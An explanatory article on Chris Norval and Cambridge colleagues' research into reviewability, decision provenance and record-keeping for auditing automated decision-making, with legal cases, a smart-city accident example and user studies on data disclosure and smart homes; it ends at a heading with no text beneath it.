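# Chris Norval and colleagues on reviewability, record-keeping and auditing of automated decision-making

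## What is reviewability, and what part did Chris Norval have in it?

Automated decision-making (ADM) means making decisions about people or organisations wholly or partly by automated processes. It includes systems that only advise a person, who then makes the final decision. Banks use ADM for loans, and governments use it for benefits, visas and policing. *The Inscrutable Code?* (2025), a study of the weak scrutiny of automated government in the United Kingdom, reports that the British government has used at least 55 ADM systems, many of them poorly understood.

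Reviewability is a proposal for holding organisations to account for automated decision-making (ADM). Under this proposal, organisations should design their software and procedures to leave records, so that outsiders can later examine the whole process behind a decision. Researchers in the Compliant and Accountable Systems group at the University of Cambridge developed the idea. Chris Norval, a computer scientist who worked in the group, co-wrote the paper on one of reviewability's main technical components and led the work that applied reviewability to connected devices. His colleagues wrote the papers that set out reviewability for ADM.

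Universal Credit, Britain's main working-age benefit, shows why the whole process matters. New claimants can ask for an advance payment. Since around 2022, as Counsel's *Good decision making* describes, the Department for Work and Pensions has run these requests through a machine learning model trained on past fraudulent claims. The model gives each claimant a risk score, and staff review those who score above a threshold. An honest claimant could lose her advance for several reasons. The model may have scored her wrongly, the past cases may reflect whom investigators used to suspect, or a manager may have set the threshold too low. The department may have commissioned the tool for one purpose and drifted into using it for another, or the official who reviewed her file may have had only two minutes and a habit of trusting the score. A perfect account of how the model produced her score would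 expose the scoring error and perhaps hint at the problem with the past cases, but it would miss the other faults.

For this reason, *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (Cobbe, Lee and Singh, 2021) treats ADM as a process that involves people as well as machines, and that runs from a system's conception through its use and consequences to any later investigation. *Towards an accountable Internet of Things* (Norval, Cobbe and Singh, 2021) defines a reviewable system as one whose design and operation record and expose the information others need to assess both the technology and the organisation around it. These records include minutes, contracts and risk assessments as well as logs, which software writes automatically while it runs.

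What others need depends on who they are. Here the group drew on Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, who describes accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Cobbe and colleagues use his five kinds of relationship, which are political, legal, administrative, professional and social. In the benefits example, the department is the actor, and its forums might include a parliamentary committee, a court, the public auditors, fellow statisticians and a welfare charity. The actor is always a person or an organisation. *Decision Provenance* (Singh, Cobbe and Norval, 2018) points out that people and organisations answer for the machines under their control, so the term "accountable algorithm" is shorthand at best.

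### A method from administrative law

English administrative law, which governs how public bodies use their powers, has always dealt with human decision-makers, whose reasoning nobody can inspect directly. Cobbe (2019), in *Administrative law and the machines of government*, worked out which questions this law would raise about automated decisions in the public sector. Cobbe and Singh (2020), in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, drew on earlier work of this kind to introduce reviewability.

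The central procedure is judicial review. Sales (2025), in *AI and Public Law*, a lecture he gave as a justice of the UK Supreme Court, explains that the judge asks whether the body followed a fair procedure, stayed within its legal powers, and made a decision within the range of reasonable responses. In some cases the judge also asks whether the decision was proportionate. The judge typically does not ask whether it was a good one. Williams (2022), in *Rethinking Administrative Law for Algorithmic Decision Making*, likens the court to a referee, who steps in when a player breaks a rule but does not change the score.

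Public bodies also have no general duty to give reasons. Sales lists the exceptions: a statute may impose such a duty, the law usually implies one where the decision resembles a court's, and fairness may require one in particular circumstances. Outside those exceptions, a judge may have to assess a decision without a statement of reasons, relying mostly on written evidence of how the body made it. Reviewability applies the same approach to automated decisions. A reviewer can often hold a department to account without seeing inside its model, just as a court can hold a minister to account without knowing what the minister was thinking.

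Under the rule on relevant considerations, a public body must weigh everything that the law makes relevant to a decision and nothing that the law makes irrelevant. The textbook illustration, from the *Wednesbury* case of 1947, is a school that dismisses a teacher for having red hair. If an education authority used a model to choose which teachers to dismiss, Cobbe and colleagues suggest that a reviewer could test for irrelevant factors without examining the model's internal workings. The reviewer would look for hair colour first among the variables the developers chose for the model (feature selection), then in the past cases from which it learned (the training data), and finally in the inputs it received about the particular teacher. The authority would have to explain any appearance of hair colour in these places, but if there were none, the model could not have used it directly.

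That argument depends on the word "directly". Machine learning models work by correlation, and Williams gives an example of the trouble this causes. A marketing company found from polling data that HP Sauce, a British condiment, was the favourite brand of people who voted to leave the European Union. If an official decision depended on how a person had voted, a model might predict the vote well from sauce purchases, but hardly anyone would accept sauce as a reason. Similarly, a model with no access to hair colour could use purchases of strong sunscreen instead.

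Good records would at least show sunscreen among the features, so the reviewer would know to ask about it. Whether sunscreen counts as a relevant consideration is a legal question, and Williams thinks the law on relevance will need to become considerably more sophisticated before it can answer such questions. A listed variable may also have had no influence on the result, and a reviewer would have to examine the model to find out. The method is therefore good at establishing what a system could have used, but weaker at establishing what affected the result.

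Even so, a court can learn a lot about a system without looking inside the model. In *Bridges*, which the Court of Appeal decided in 2020, a man challenged South Wales Police over cameras that compared the faces of passers-by with a watchlist. Williams reports that the force's evidence covered 290 alerts, 208 of them false. The false share was 66% of alerts for men and 82% for women, though the officer who reviewed them saw no sign of bias. An expert witness replied that the force could not assess bias without thoroughly evaluating who was in the software's training data. The force did not know, and the supplier withheld the details as commercially sensitive.

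The force lost because it had no clear guidance on where officers could use the cameras or whom they could put on the watchlist, and because it had not done all it reasonably could to check that the software was free of unacceptable bias by race or sex. Both findings concerned things the force had failed to write down or find out, which reviewability covers, and neither depended on how the software matched faces.

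*Bridges* also shows that keeping more records can conflict with protecting privacy. The force immediately deleted the data of everyone who triggered no alert, to protect their privacy. The court understood why, but held that those data would have been needed to assess bias.

### What explanations can and cannot do

Much of the technical research on accountability has focused on explainability, meaning methods that make a model's workings or a particular output understandable to people. Cobbe and Singh accept that explanations are useful in some contexts, but they object that explanations describe the model and so leave out most of the process that a regulator or court has to assess.

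Cobbe and colleagues also object that if accountability depends on explanations to the people affected, those people have to do the work. The woman who lost her advance would have to obtain the explanation, understand it, spot the mistake and find a way to contest it, though she probably has the least time, money and expertise of anyone involved. However hard she tried, she would miss some faults, because she sees only one decision. Sales observes that bias in an opaque system may be very difficult to detect until the system has made enough decisions for a pattern to emerge. An auditor with good records could see all of those decisions.

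There is some evidence that challenges by individuals are a weak check. AUSPUBLAW's *Struggling to Combat the Code* (2025), a commentary on an Australian public law site, reports very few legal challenges to automated decisions in the UK over ten years, even though automation is widespread in many government processes. The burden on claimants is a plausible cause, but the low number of cases doesn't prove it. Williams mentions two threatened actions, over an exam-grading algorithm and a visa-sorting tool, that never reached a hearing because the authorities abandoned the systems first. Those challenges succeeded in a sense, but they wouldn't appear in a count of judgments.

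Another argument for keeping records is that judges are wary of a public body that gives new reasons for a decision after someone has challenged it, particularly when no record from the time supports them. Sales would apply the same wariness to automated decisions. Many explanation techniques also work after the event, by reconstructing what probably drove an output, whereas a record made at the time of the decision is harder to tailor to the dispute. But Sales thinks the law should be readier to accept later reasons from automated systems than from officials, because demanding reasons on the spot could slow the systems down.

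Explanations are still useful. Engineers use them to find out why a model is going wrong, and some disputes are about the model itself. In Houston, Texas, a school district rated its teachers with scores from a privately developed algorithm, and could dismiss them for poor scores. The teachers argued that they had no meaningful way to check whether their scores had been calculated correctly. In 2017 a federal court refused to throw out their claim, the parties settled, and the district stopped using the scores. Procurement files and minutes of meetings would have been little help to those teachers, because they needed to see the calculation itself.

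Sales expects more cases like this, in which claimants have to obtain the code and courts have to hear experts on how it works. Norval and colleagues concede that opening up code will help in some cases but not all. The framework that Cobbe and colleagues propose includes explanations among the many kinds of record an organisation might keep. The criticism of explainability is therefore only that explanations are not enough on their own.

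### Four tests for useful information

An organisation could keep exhaustive records and still be impossible to hold to account, for instance if it handed a claimant a million lines of log. Cobbe and colleagues therefore ask for "contextually appropriate" information. It should be relevant to the kind of accountability in question, accurate (which includes being complete and representative as well as correct), proportionate to the level of transparency the situation requires, and comprehensible to its likely recipients.

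Under these tests, different people can need very different disclosures about the same system. An auditor who suspects that the benefits model is biased needs error rates for different groups, covering both the claimants it picked out and those it passed over. The woman who lost her advance needs to know which facts about her the department used, and whether an official looked at them properly. Sending her the auditor's tables would meet the test of accuracy but not that of comprehensibility.

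The tests also conflict with each other. A complete record is rarely easy to follow, and summarising it so that anyone can follow it may make it unrepresentative. The organisation whose conduct is at issue is the first to strike the balance. It has to decide early what to record, because it cannot go back and record a meeting or data flow it missed, so it must guess which forums will later ask for the records.

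### Who wrote what

Norval's first contribution was a 2018 paper with Jatinder Singh and Jennifer Cobbe, which came before the group's main papers on reviewability. It proposed decision provenance, which is information about the data flows that led to a decision and those that followed from it, including the parties involved. Cobbe wrote the 2019 article on administrative law alone. She and Singh introduced reviewability for automated decision-making in 2020, and Michelle Seng Ah Lee joined them for the fuller framework of 2021. Norval did not co-write these three works, so he should not be credited with the argument from administrative law or the case against relying on explanations.

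Norval is the first author of the 2021 chapter on the Internet of Things, meaning everyday devices that exchange data over networks. He and his colleagues restate the definition of reviewability and the four tests, then apply them to settings such as a smart home, where a weather service, a thermostat and a prediction model from different companies may contribute to one outcome. They use decision provenance as a main way to keep such systems reviewable, which connects Norval's earlier work to his colleagues' framework.

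Norval's background is in human-computer interaction. His 2014 doctorate at the University of Dundee examined why older adults were less likely than younger ones to use social networking sites. He is now a lecturer in computer science at the University of Aberdeen, as part of its joint institute with South China Normal University.

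## What should be recorded, and how can a decision be traced across organisations?

The 2021 framework by Cobbe and colleagues divides automated decision-making into four stages and twelve steps. At each step, the organisation identifies who is responsible, who might later ask them to account for their actions, and which records they would need to do so. The framework groups the responsible people into managers, who decide to adopt the system and set its purpose; developers, who build it; and users, the staff who make decisions with it.

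| Stage | Steps | Examples of records | Who would keep them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commissioning | Procurement, problem definition, impact assessment | Supplier contracts; board minutes on why the organisation wants the system; the risk assessment and any changes it led to | Managers |
| Model building | Data collection, pre-processing, training, testing | A description of where the data came from; reasons for choosing each input; test results for different groups of people | Developers, with managers approving key choices |
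| Decision-making | Deployment, use, consequences | Staff training materials; logs of the inputs and outputs for each decision; a note of what the organisation did as a result | Users and managers, with developers handling technical logs |
| Investigation | Audit, disclosure | Audit findings and the repairs that followed; a list of what the organisation released, to whom and on what basis | Managers, with help from developers and users |

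Teams can move back and forth between the steps, and some systems skip a few. Earlier accounts of machine learning mostly covered the steps from collecting data to deploying the model. Cobbe and colleagues added commissioning and investigation because people make many of the important choices in those steps. If the benefits department had bought its fraud model for one purpose and gradually started using it for another, a reviewer would need the original statement of purpose to notice the change.

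During commissioning, a buyer can also secure access to a supplier's records. In Australia, an applicant for a rent subsidy could not find out how software had calculated the subsidy, because another company owned the system and protected it as intellectual property. Under the framework, there should therefore be ways to audit suppliers or compel them to provide information. A buyer can presumably negotiate these terms more easily before signing the contract than after a dispute has begun.

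In model building, the most useful records often concern choices that look purely technical. One American model predicted whether defendants would reoffend. Among those who committed no further offence, the model had rated black defendants medium or high risk at more than double the rate for white defendants. The developers replied that the model was fair because black and white defendants with the same score reoffended at about the same rate. An imperfect model generally cannot meet both standards of fairness when the two groups reoffend at different overall rates. Someone has to choose between the standards, so a reviewer needs a record of who chose and why.

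Records of use have to show what happened, because daily practice tends to drift from the manual. *Accountability Capture* (Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues, 2025), which Norval co-wrote, separates records about a system, such as plans and test results, from records the system produces as it runs. A reviewer needs both. The benefits department's manual might require an official to consider each flagged claim carefully, while the log shows that officials closed most files within seconds and always accepted the score. With only the manual, the reviewer would think the safeguard worked.

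### Where one organisation's records run out

The framework works best when one organisation controls the whole process. In *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023), two of whom helped write the framework, list it among proposals that take the viewpoint of a single organisation. They argue that this viewpoint fits modern software less and less well because companies now build products from services that other companies run.

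In one of their examples, a company sells universities exam-monitoring software that repackages Amazon's facial recognition service. If the software repeatedly fails to recognise a student, the university can record the student's image and the failed match, but not how Amazon trained or tested the model. The university may not know that Amazon is involved. If the model performs badly on some groups of people, every product built on it will have the same problem.

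Cobbe, Veale and Singh call this limit the "accountability horizon". An organisation usually knows which companies it deals with directly, and perhaps which companies those deal with, but little beyond that. Suppliers also often don't know what their customers use the service for. This weakens risk assessments, because a good one requires knowing how the model was made and how people will use it, and in many cases nobody knows both.

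The chain of suppliers can change from one run to the next, so a complete list of them would show only which companies could have been involved in a decision. A camera service that detects a face might send the image to a second company for identification, and the result might trigger an alert from a third. If the camera service detects no face, the other two companies play no part. Identifying the companies that were involved in a decision therefore requires a record of that particular run.

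*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) suggests that suppliers also withhold what they know about risks, mostly to protect commercial secrets. Contracts that demand more openness would help, but some risks arise only when several companies' products interact, so no supplier could have disclosed them in advance.

Cobbe, Norval and Singh (2020), in *What lies beneath*, complained that there was no legal or technical means of uncovering the supply chains behind online services. Outsiders can now see more of these chains. Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, started from 36 developers of large models and used automated searches to collect over 13,000 public documents. From these they mapped relationships among about 9,700 organisations. They still describe the links between organisations as poorly documented, and their map omits private deals. Even a perfect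 map of this kind would show only who supplies whom, so an investigator would need records made as the data moved to find out whose data affected the student's exam.

### How decision provenance works

Decision provenance is meant to supply those records. Singh and colleagues adapted it from scientific computing, where researchers record the history of their data so that others can reproduce their results. They compare it to tracking physical goods through a supply chain.

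Each time data passes from one component or organisation to another, software records where the data came from, where it went and how it was processed. The record can also include context, such as how the system was configured, what staff did and any conditions on the data's use. If someone allowed a company to use her address for deliveries but not for advertising, that condition can be passed on with the address. The records need not contain the personal data itself, and Norval and colleagues expect them to consist largely of information about the processing.

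An investigator must also be able to match the recorded output of one step with the input of the next, so the organisations need to describe their data in compatible ways. Singh and colleagues point to W3C PROV, a standard for describing the history of data, though they think accountability may need extra vocabulary.

Suppose that the benefits model takes earnings figures from a tax agency, which collects them from employers. A claimant loses her advance, and a reviewer traces the decision back. The official relied on a risk score, the score came from a particular version of the model, and one of the model's inputs was an earnings figure double the correct amount. The tax agency had passed that figure on unchanged from an employer who had entered a month's pay twice. If every input had been correct, the reviewer would have had reason to suspect the model and could have checked the records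 of its training and testing.

The reviewer can also follow the chain forwards from the mistake. The same wrong figure may have gone to a housing office and a student loan company, which may also have made bad decisions. The employer may have entered other people's pay twice too. Following the data forwards can reveal people who were harmed but never complained.

Software can also check the records while the system is running, not only after a decision, and act on what it finds. It could block data that has passed its expiry date, ignore readings from an unreliable source, or stop a model from processing data very different from its training data. It could also alert users when an app starts sending their information to a new advertising network. These checks only catch problems that somebody has anticipated, at least well enough to define normal behaviour.

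There are two main ways to capture the information. Programmers can build recording into each application, which keeps the records focused but misses anything they didn't think to include. Or the operating system can record every flow of data between applications. This misses much less, but it produces enormous, complicated records and normally covers only the machines where it is installed. Neither method can capture why an official overrode a score unless the official writes the reason down. Singh and colleagues expect real systems to need a combination of methods.

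The harder problem is getting separate companies to take part, since they may be competitors and their records could be used against them. Each company would probably store its own records, so an investigator would need a way to search across all of them. Singh and colleagues presented decision provenance as a direction for research and left open how companies would share the records and how long they should keep them.

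### A worked example: the traffic accident

Norval and colleagues illustrate the method with an invented accident in a smart city, where streetlights, vehicles and emergency services share data. The example shows how an investigation might go, but it does not test whether the method works, because they chose both the faults and which records would be available.

A car hits a pedestrian at a busy crossing near a sporting event, and the ambulance takes a very long time to arrive. A regulator commissions an investigation. The pedestrian says the driver ran a red light, a witness says the streetlights were unusually dark, and the ambulance driver says they had been in the area until they were told to go elsewhere.

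The car brakes automatically when it detects a hazard. It didn't brake, so the driver concludes that the pedestrian must have stepped out suddenly. The car's records undermine this. Its logs show that the sensors were working, and its camera footage shows that the light was red. The decision provenance records, which contain the vision model's inputs and outputs, show that the model detected neither the red light nor the pedestrian.

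The carmaker had bought that model from another company, and each car ran its own copy. The update history shows that this car's copy was seven months old. The supplier's documents on training and performance show that the model was much less accurate in the dark, and its change log shows that a recent update had improved its accuracy in those conditions. The carmaker argues that the driver should have installed updates and paid more attention to the road. The supplier produces a contract requiring regular updates and evidence that it had discussed the low-light problem with the carmaker.

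The investigator finds that the carmaker was wrong to rely on drivers to update the software, but accepts that the driver may also have been at fault. The records establish what each party knew and did, but how much responsibility a driver should bear for the software in a car is a legal question.

The investigator next asks why the street was dark. The city had hired a contractor whose system dims the lights on empty streets to save electricity. The contractor's log shows that a mapping service had reported no people or vehicles there, so judging by the log alone, the system worked correctly. The investigator finds the fault only by comparing the log with the car's footage, which shows a crowded street. The mapping service then checks its release schedule and finds that a temporary update had apparently corrupted its data, for which the contractor had no backup source.

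The mapping service's access logs show that the company positioning the city's emergency vehicles had retrieved the same wrong data. That company's records show that its software had classed the area as low risk and redirected ambulances away from it. The software also used information from the carmaker's vehicles and a history of past emergency calls. Staff were supposed to adjust the history for large events, but the records contain no entry for the sporting event, and the investigator finds that staff had not followed the procedure for several weeks. Had they followed it, an ambulance would have been nearby. The investigator could recognise the missing entry as a fault only by knowing what the procedure required.

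The ambulance company says in its defence that it uses several sources of data. But the carmaker's vehicles had also reported few people on the street, and the chapter doesn't explain why. One plausible reason is that they used the same vision model and missed the pedestrians in the same dim light. If so, the sources were less independent than they seemed, and investigators would need records from several companies to discover this.

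The investigator has a much easier job than a real one might. The carmaker had required its suppliers by contract to keep records, the footage survived, and every company cooperated. If the mapping service had kept no access logs, or had refused to hand them over, the investigator would have found it harder to connect the dark street with the late ambulance. The story also assumes that nobody falsified the records.

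### The costs of recording too much

Cobbe and colleagues argue against recording everything, partly because it would take vast amounts of storage. On small connected devices, constant recording could also slow down the system it is supposed to document. Reviewers would have to search through far more detail than they could use, and an organisation could deliberately hide something among the excess records.

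Records can also become a means of surveillance. They often contain information about people, including vulnerable people, that the police or other agencies may want for their own purposes. Employers can also use them to monitor staff. Chappidi and colleagues surveyed 100 people in 21 countries who build, manage or use algorithmic systems, and 47% said their organisations used records to monitor or improve staff performance. Twenty-three respondents said employees had resisted or evaded record-keeping. One described colleagues altering large amounts of data to meet their targets and changing it back after the audit, so surveillance can also make records less accurate.

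In the same survey, 58 respondents said that record-keeping had changed their organisations, and 50 of them thought the changes were positive. The respondents came from an online recruitment platform and mostly had five years' experience or less, so the survey is better evidence that these problems exist than of how common they are. Organisations kept most of these records for their own purposes, such as improving performance, so the results don't show how staff would react to records kept mainly for outside reviewers.

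To limit these drawbacks, the group recommends that organisations record only what is relevant and proportionate for the people likely to need it, encrypt the records, restrict access to them, and log who looks at them. The carmaker in the example does some of this. Its cars send basic information about their systems to the company but keep camera footage and movement data on board, where the investigator can retrieve them after an accident. This is much less intrusive than sending all the footage, though every car still carries recordings of passers-by who never agreed to be filmed.

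The accountability horizon makes it harder to choose what to record. As Cobbe, Veale and Singh point out, a company that doesn't know who relies on its service may not know whom it will have to answer to, or which records to keep for them. The mapping service had no obvious reason to expect that its access logs would help explain a late ambulance.

A reasonable compromise would be to record widely who sent data to whom, but keep the contents much more selectively. Norval and colleagues note that even a bare record that one company used another's service and passed the result to a third can indicate where a problem may have started. Such records would need less storage and reveal less about individuals than full logs, although a list of which services handled a person's data can still be sensitive. The investigator could have used them to identify which companies to ask, though not to learn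 that the vision model had missed the pedestrian.

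## What happened when the group tested logging and disclosure?

How widely an organisation can record depends partly on the device that does the recording. Cloete, Norval and Singh (2021), in *Auditable Augmented/Mixed/Virtual Reality*, measured the overhead of recording in a demanding kind of software called XR, which lays digital images over a view of the real world or replaces that view. XR often runs on battery-powered devices with limited storage, and it has to redraw the picture dozens of times a second because even a slight lag can make users feel sick. It can also cause injuries, for instance if an overlay hides a manhole from someone wearing a headset.

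### Recording on a mobile device

After such an accident, an investigator would want to know what the wearer saw, what was really there, and what the app was responding to. In an earlier survey of developers, Cloete and colleagues found few tools for collecting this evidence. The few developers who thought about auditing in a broad sense often had to write their own tools, so their records were unlikely to be consistent.

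They therefore built Droiditor, a free tool for Android devices. It can film the screen or take screenshots, save the camera's picture without the overlay, and record sound. It can also save sensor readings, the network addresses that the app contacts, and the user's actions on the controls. Comparing the screen with the plain camera picture would show whether a graphic had covered the manhole. Droiditor can also record things the app ignores. A navigation app may not need the microphone, for example, but a recorded siren could help explain why its user was distracted.

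Developers choose which of these sources to record, and can change the settings while the app is running to record more when a situation becomes risky. They can also have the tool process the data before saving it, for example by compressing images or masking faces.

To measure Droiditor's overhead, Cloete and colleagues added it to a sample app from Google and ran the app on a Samsung tablet, with 20 runs of 60 seconds for each experiment. With everything except screenshots switched on, the app still drew about 60 frames a second, the most the tablet could show. Energy use rose by about 15%. Storage was the bigger problem, because the tool produced about 1.3 gigabytes a minute. They estimate that the tablet would be full after about 45 minutes, while its battery would last about 140. Even that estimate seems to assume that all 64 gigabytes of storage were free at the start.

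Screenshots used far more resources. Saving every frame as a separate image roughly tripled processor use and raised energy use by about half. The frame rate fell to about 48 frames a second, though the researchers didn't notice the drop when they tried the app by hand. One minute of screenshots took up 6.3 gigabytes.

Several methods reduced this overhead. Heavy compression shrank each image from about 1.8 megabytes to 74 kilobytes and cut energy use by about 23%. Saving only every tenth, twentieth or thirtieth frame also helped. But both methods lose some evidence. At 60 frames a second, keeping every thirtieth frame means keeping one picture each half-second, so a misleading instruction that flashed up for a quarter of a second might not be recorded. Streaming the images to another computer saved storage, but the screenshots needed about 70 megabytes a second over a wireless connection,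 which a technician in a remote place is unlikely to have.

Masking faces in screenshots to protect bystanders increased processor use by about 42% and energy use by about 12% on average. Masking also creates the difficulty that arose in *Bridges*, because an auditor may need to see the faces to check for bias.

These figures come from one simple app on a tablet that stood still and pointed at the same target throughout. An app that already uses most of a device's capacity could fail under the extra load, so recording could cause the kind of accident it was meant to explain. The experiments measured only the resources that recording uses. Nobody staged an accident and asked an investigator to find the cause from the files, so the experiments don't show which recordings are useful enough to justify those resources.

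Droiditor leaves that choice to the developer. Norval, Cloete and Singh followed it in 2023 with *Navigating the Audit Landscape*, which offers developers a framework for building XR software that others can audit. The group had also considered what to record about AI models that companies offer as an online service. *Monitoring AI Services for Misuse* (2021), which Norval co-wrote, is about detecting customers who use such models for harmful purposes. Cloete and colleagues cite the group's work on misuse as an example of using a taxonomy, or structured set of categories, to describe the information an auditor would need, and suggest that other fields could do the same.

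### Turning data into something people can read

Data protection law lets people ask a company for a copy of the personal data it holds about them. In *Disclosure by Design*, Norval, Cornelius and colleagues (2022) tried this with 20 popular services, including music, exercise and food delivery apps. They used each service for a while, then requested their data or downloaded it with the company's own tool.

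Most of the services sent several files in formats designed for software. Times often appeared as a count of seconds since 1970, and one distance was "5008", with no unit. Many files contained database keys that meant nothing outside the company. Details of a run could be in one file and its map coordinates in another, so a reader would need technical skill to put them together. The researchers didn't choose the 20 services to be representative, but they note that earlier studies found the same problems.

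Norval and colleagues argue that companies should design a disclosure as they would design an app, by starting from what the reader wants to know. To show how, they invented a fitness app that tracks runs and plays music. It also infers things about its users, such as their eating preferences and mental well-being, to target adverts. They then made two disclosures for this app containing the same information. The first combined files in the form that real companies had sent.

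For the second, they adapted document engineering, a method for working out what information a set of documents contains and how to structure it. It is usually used to turn documents that people read into formats that computers can exchange, but the researchers did the reverse. They sorted the contents of the 20 disclosures into 16 categories, such as purchases, location and inferences about the user. They then linked related data and built web pages covering the user's account, activities and advertising profile. A run now appeared on a map, with ordinary dates and units, and short notes explained how the company used the data.

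They recruited 123 people in the UK through Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each participant tried both versions in random order, using each to find the date they had accepted the terms of service, the distance of a particular run, and the reason they had seen a particular advert. Participants said how certain they were of each answer, then filled in a standard usability questionnaire scored from 0 to 100.

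| Median result | Files like those companies send | Redesigned pages |
|---|---|---|
| Usability, all responses | 25 | 87.5 |
| Usability, first version seen only | 32.5 | 80 |
| Same, people with little or no technical knowledge | 25 | 72.5 |
| Same, people with advanced or expert knowledge | 43.75 | 80 |
| Questions answered out of three, first version seen only | 2 | 3 |
| Questions answered with the person "very certain", first version seen only | 1 | 3 |

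Earlier research on the questionnaire puts a "poor" system at about 36 and a "good" one at about 71. The gap between the raw files and the redesigned pages is still very large when comparing only the first version each person saw. This is the fairest comparison, because someone who has just struggled through the raw files may rate the next version generously. Even the experts typically scored the raw files below 51, the level that counts as "okay". When asked directly, 98% of participants preferred the redesigned pages.

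The participants also ranked their reasons for wanting such data. Among their top three, 64% included checking that a company held nothing they didn't want it to have, and about half included concern about or distrust of the company. Only 14% included moving their data to another service, the use that machine-readable files suit best. Most people wanted to check up on the company, but companies were sending them material better suited to a software engineer. Some participants used the new pages to check up on the imaginary company. They were uneasy about how much it had guessed about them, and one decided against buying an Apple Watch.

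The study measured how confident people felt, not whether they had understood correctly. This is an important weakness because a clear, attractive page could make people confident even when they have misunderstood it. *A Room With an Overview* (Norval and Singh, 2024) describes similar false confidence in an experiment by two other researchers, Yarosh and Zave. They told 20 people about a smart lock with four automatic features, then asked whether the door would be locked in each of 20 situations. The participants said they understood how the features worked together, but their understanding did not match what the lock would do.

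The people in the disclosure study were also looking at an invented person's data, with nothing at stake. Norval and colleagues accept that these online volunteers were probably unrepresentative of the public. The researchers wanted their pages to inform people, but a company might use the same design skills to steer readers away from something embarrassing. Norval and colleagues therefore recommend sending the raw files with the pages so that an expert can compare the two. The expert could catch a misleading page this way, but might not notice data that the company had left out of both.

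### What people want to know about a smart home

The disclosure study tested the researchers' own design. In *A Room With an Overview*, a study of smart homes, Norval and Singh instead began by asking what people wanted to know.

In the first of three studies, the group surveyed 126 people on Mechanical Turk, 94% of whom had at least one smart device at home. The survey described situations in which something had gone wrong or looked suspicious, and most participants answered questions about two of them. In one, the windows of a smart home have opened by themselves on a very cold night. They are supposed to open only when it is warm inside, but one of the three indoor temperature sensors has been reading far too high since just after midnight. Before learning about the sensor, participants said what they would most want to find out.

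In 49% of responses about the windows, participants asked which data source had triggered them, and in 45% of responses about a smart lock that failed to secure the front door, they asked the equivalent question. Decision provenance is meant to record this information, and the participants asked for it without having heard of the idea. In two other cases, a voice assistant and a fridge might have been passing on personal information. In a little over half the responses, participants wanted to know what information had left the house, and in some they asked who could see it (21% for the voice assistant and 35% for the fridge).

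Many people also wanted to be able to stop the problem from happening again, a theme in 44% of responses about the lock and 33% of those about the fridge. A record of the fault would help them only if they could also change a setting, switch the device off or complain to someone.

More than 80% of the participants were at least somewhat concerned about how smart devices operate, and a similar share were interested in learning more. They may not be typical, as 45% described their technical knowledge as advanced or expert and none were 60 or older. The survey also recorded only stated interest, so it can't show how many of them would open a log on an ordinary evening.

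For the second study, Norval and Singh ran two design workshops, one with five people from the survey and the other with six computer science students. Each group listed requirements for a more transparent smart home, and the two lists had 55 items in total. The requirements about transparency fell into five categories: overseeing the home, exploring how it worked, investigating particular events, getting alerts about unusual behaviour, and having information that was easy to use.

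The groups then sketched a control panel and worked out how they would use it to investigate two puzzles. In the first, a light bulb keeps changing colour and flashing because someone overseas is controlling it. In the second, a family installs a doorbell camera overlooking the garden and soon starts seeing gardening adverts on television. The adverts are based on the gardening programmes the family watches and the equipment it has bought online, so the records would show that the family was wrong to suspect the doorbell.

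The two groups worked separately but produced similar panels. Both included a warning on the home screen when something was wrong, a list of devices, records of connections, and a page showing what advertisers had inferred about the household. Both also included system logs, though they had spent much of their discussion on friendlier ways to explain what the home was doing. They seem to have wanted a simple explanation first, with details available if needed.

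The similarity is encouraging, but both groups had the same puzzles and the same researcher guiding them. When a group designed a page of logs, the researcher told them what the logs would reveal, so nobody had to find the overseas requests among thousands of ordinary entries. That might be the hardest part of a real investigation. The third study surveyed 56 new people about the workshops' results, and Norval and Singh conclude that the findings appear to hold for them too. The survey tested whether other people agreed with the ideas and did not involve a working system in a real home.

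*Mind The Gap* (2024), another paper Norval co-wrote, is about the people who design algorithmic systems and about the standards for making such systems transparent to users.

### Checking what companies do now

The group has also looked at what manufacturers do, which surveys and prototypes can't show. The University of Cambridge announced this year-long investigation, carried out with Imperial College London. The researchers set out to find where data from products such as smart printers, doorbells and toys goes, and whether the companies involved comply with the law.

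*Data rights in the consumer Internet of Things*, by Hudig, Norval and Singh, describes some results from monitoring what devices transmit. *Rights Out of Sight*, by Hudig, Mandalari, Norval and three colleagues (2025), also covers how smart consumer products handle data and the gaps in what users can find out about it.

Of all the group's methods, monitoring real devices comes closest to an outside audit, because it examines products people can buy, made by companies that have reasons to be evasive. It could show that a doorbell had contacted an advertising company, whether or not the manufacturer wanted anyone to know. But encryption often hides what a device sends, and a researcher watching a home network can't see where the data goes after it reaches the first company. A request for personal data could fill part of that gap, because the manufacturer's reply should also cover why it uses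 the data and which companies, or kinds of company, receive it. The researcher would have to rely on the manufacturer's word, but could compare it with the monitoring results. A regulator could then ask the manufacturer about any company that the doorbell had contacted but the reply had left out.

Other researchers have found problems with data access at much larger companies. *Setting the Course but Forgetting to Steer* (2026) examined how Instagram, TikTok and YouTube respond when users ask for their data. Based on their findings, the researchers called for clearer guidance from regulators, stricter enforcement and more commitment from the platforms. The difficulties that Norval and colleagues met in 2022 therefore don't seem to have been temporary or limited to small firms with few designers.

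### From records to a real case

The tablet experiments and the user studies tested parts of the process separately. None of them gave records to an auditor, a regulator or a judge and measured whether the records improved the investigation. Members of the public tried the disclosures, which showed an invented person's account, exercise and advertising data but no minutes, contracts or test results.

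Researchers could test this directly by planting several faults in a copy of the benefits system from the earlier example, such as a duplicated earnings figure and a threshold that someone had changed without approval. They could then ask two groups of auditors to investigate, and give only one group the full records. They could measure how many faults each group found, how long they took, and how often they blamed the wrong party. The last measure matters because extra records could mislead the auditors as well as help them.

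Legal cases would be harder to test this way. A claimant might receive a clear and accurate record of how she lost her advance, but her appeal could still fail because she missed a deadline, could not afford a lawyer, or had no legal ground to challenge the mistake. To find out whether the records help, researchers would have to follow real claimants through their appeals and compare departments that keep such records with those that don't.

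## How far does the law require such records, and would they be enough?

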